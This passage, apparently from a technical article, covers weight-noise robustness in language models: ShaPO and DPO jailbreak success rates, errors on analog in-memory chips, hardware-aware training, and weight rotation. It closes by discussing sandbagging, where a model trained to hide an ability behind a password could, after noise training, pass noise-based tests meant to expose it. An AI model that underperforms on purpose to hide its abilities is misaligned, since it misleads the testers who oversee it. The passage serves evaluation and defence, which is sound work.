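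Restricting SAM to selected weights helped only slightly. With the same underlying loss in LLaMA-3-8B, the average attack success rate on four unfamiliar sets of requests was 28.8 per cent without SAM, 26.8 per cent with SAM on all the weights, and 26.3 per cent with SAM on the selected ones. On requests like those used in training, attacks succeeded more often with SAM on the selected weights (27.3 per cent) than with SAM on all of them (25.6 per cent).

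The headline results look far better. ShaPO averaged 1.4 per cent on unfamiliar requests, while DPO, a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 22.9 per cent. Most of that gap seems to come from a different loss function, Dr.DPO, which reached 2.1 per cent without ShaPO. ShaPO also lowered the sharpest curvature from 9.5 under Dr.DPO to 6.2. By the quadratic formula, this would let the model withstand a worst-case weight change about 23 per cent larger for the same rise in loss.

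Yang and colleagues tested ShaPO on unfamiliar requests and with mislabelled training data, but not with random weight noise. It is a plausible remedy for a model that fails a noise test, but a developer would have to rerun the test to see whether it worked. With ShaPO, training LLaMA-3-8B took 89 minutes instead of 46.

### Chips whose weights are always noisy

Analog in-memory chips add noise to a model's weights in normal operation. These chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device and multiply by applying a voltage across it, which avoids moving weights between memory and processor. Setting the conductance leaves a small, lasting error, much like adding random noise to the weights once. Each read adds a new error, and the stored value drifts over hours and days. Converters at the edges of the array also round and clip the values going in and out.

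Together these errors can sharply reduce an ordinary model's accuracy. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated how such a chip would perform one day after the weights were stored. The accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent. The simulation also included converter errors, so the drop can't be attributed to weight noise alone.

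The usual remedy is hardware-aware training, which injects simulated chip errors while the model trains. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) used it on Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B in *Analog Foundation Models*. Under analog noise, the trained models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, while unmodified models performed worse. The training takes billions of tokens. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) describe a less demanding approach in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. It keeps the stored weights fixed and trains only low-rank adapters to compensate for the chip's errors. This improved text prediction under noise in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

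Training isn't always necessary. Karfakis and Gupta restored Phi-4 to 72.2 per cent, recovering 95 per cent of the lost accuracy, by rewriting each layer in an equivalent form:

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) (R_in (x − μ)) + Wμ

R_out and R_in are rotations, and μ is the average input. The chip stores only the rotated weights in the first bracket, and ordinary digital circuits compute the rest. In the simulated chip, the largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, and the errors grow with that scale. Rotation spreads out large weights, so the same physical error does less damage. The method worked best on vision models and larger language models.

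A standard weight-noise test would miss the improvement from rotating the weights. Independent Gaussian noise with the same σ on every weight has the same distribution after a rotation, so the original and rotated models would get the same score on average. Anyone preparing a model for a particular chip should test it with that chip's errors.

The test should also include long answers. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that earlier analog work mostly measured classification or the accuracy of single tokens, although one wrong token can cause more errors later in an answer. High accuracy on such tests doesn't show that a model will still refuse harmful requests when it runs on the chip.

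### Does training on the noise spoil the test?

If a model was trained with Gaussian noise added to its weights, passing a test with the same kind of noise may be weaker evidence of its other qualities. This problem is milder than training on a benchmark's questions, because a model can't memorise billions of random directions and every test can use new draws. If the model will run with noisy weights, as on an analog chip, the purpose of the training is to prepare it for that noise.

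The objection is stronger when noise is used as a proxy for another change, such as fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report a "strict correspondence" between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting, but their continuous-dropout model tolerated noise far better than the AdamW model and still forgot far more when fine-tuned on mathematics or code. The Gaussian-trained model tolerated noise better than the AdamW model and also forgot less, so noise tolerance sometimes carries over to fine-tuning, but the noise score alone couldn't show which model would forget less.

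Analog research has a similar gap. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) observes that most hardware-aware training targets specific hardware effects and gives little general insight into when training can compensate for errors. One encouraging sign is that, as a by-product of their training, the models of Büchel and colleagues could also be quantised for digital chips.

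A developer who has trained on noise can answer the objection with checks that played no part in the training:

- **Other changes to the weights.** Quantise the model in several formats, and count how many harmful examples it takes to remove refusal by fine-tuning. Activation noise is a further check. In *Aligned but Fragile*, whose layer scores used only weight noise and quantisation, refinement lowered the HarmBench rate under 10 per cent activation noise from 21.1 to 19.9 per cent.
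- **Noise scaled to each layer.** Training with a fixed σ can reward larger weights, which the same noise disturbs less. Reporting the size of the weights before and after training would reveal this.
- **New requests, both harmful and harmless.** A model that learned to refuse everything would look very stable under noise.
- **An equally trained control.** Give another copy the same number of ordinary training steps, save it in the same format and test it on the same draws.
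- **A new jailbreak search.** Old jailbreaks may fail only because the weights have moved.

Noise training could also make it harder to find abilities that a model is hiding. It stabilises whatever behaviour the training data rewards, including underperformance if the model was trained to underperform without a password. Adding noise would then be less likely to restore the hidden ability, and a tester who saw no improvement would have even less reason to conclude that the model was hiding nothing. Testers who use noise to look for sandbagging therefore need to know whether the developer trained the model with noise, and at what scale.
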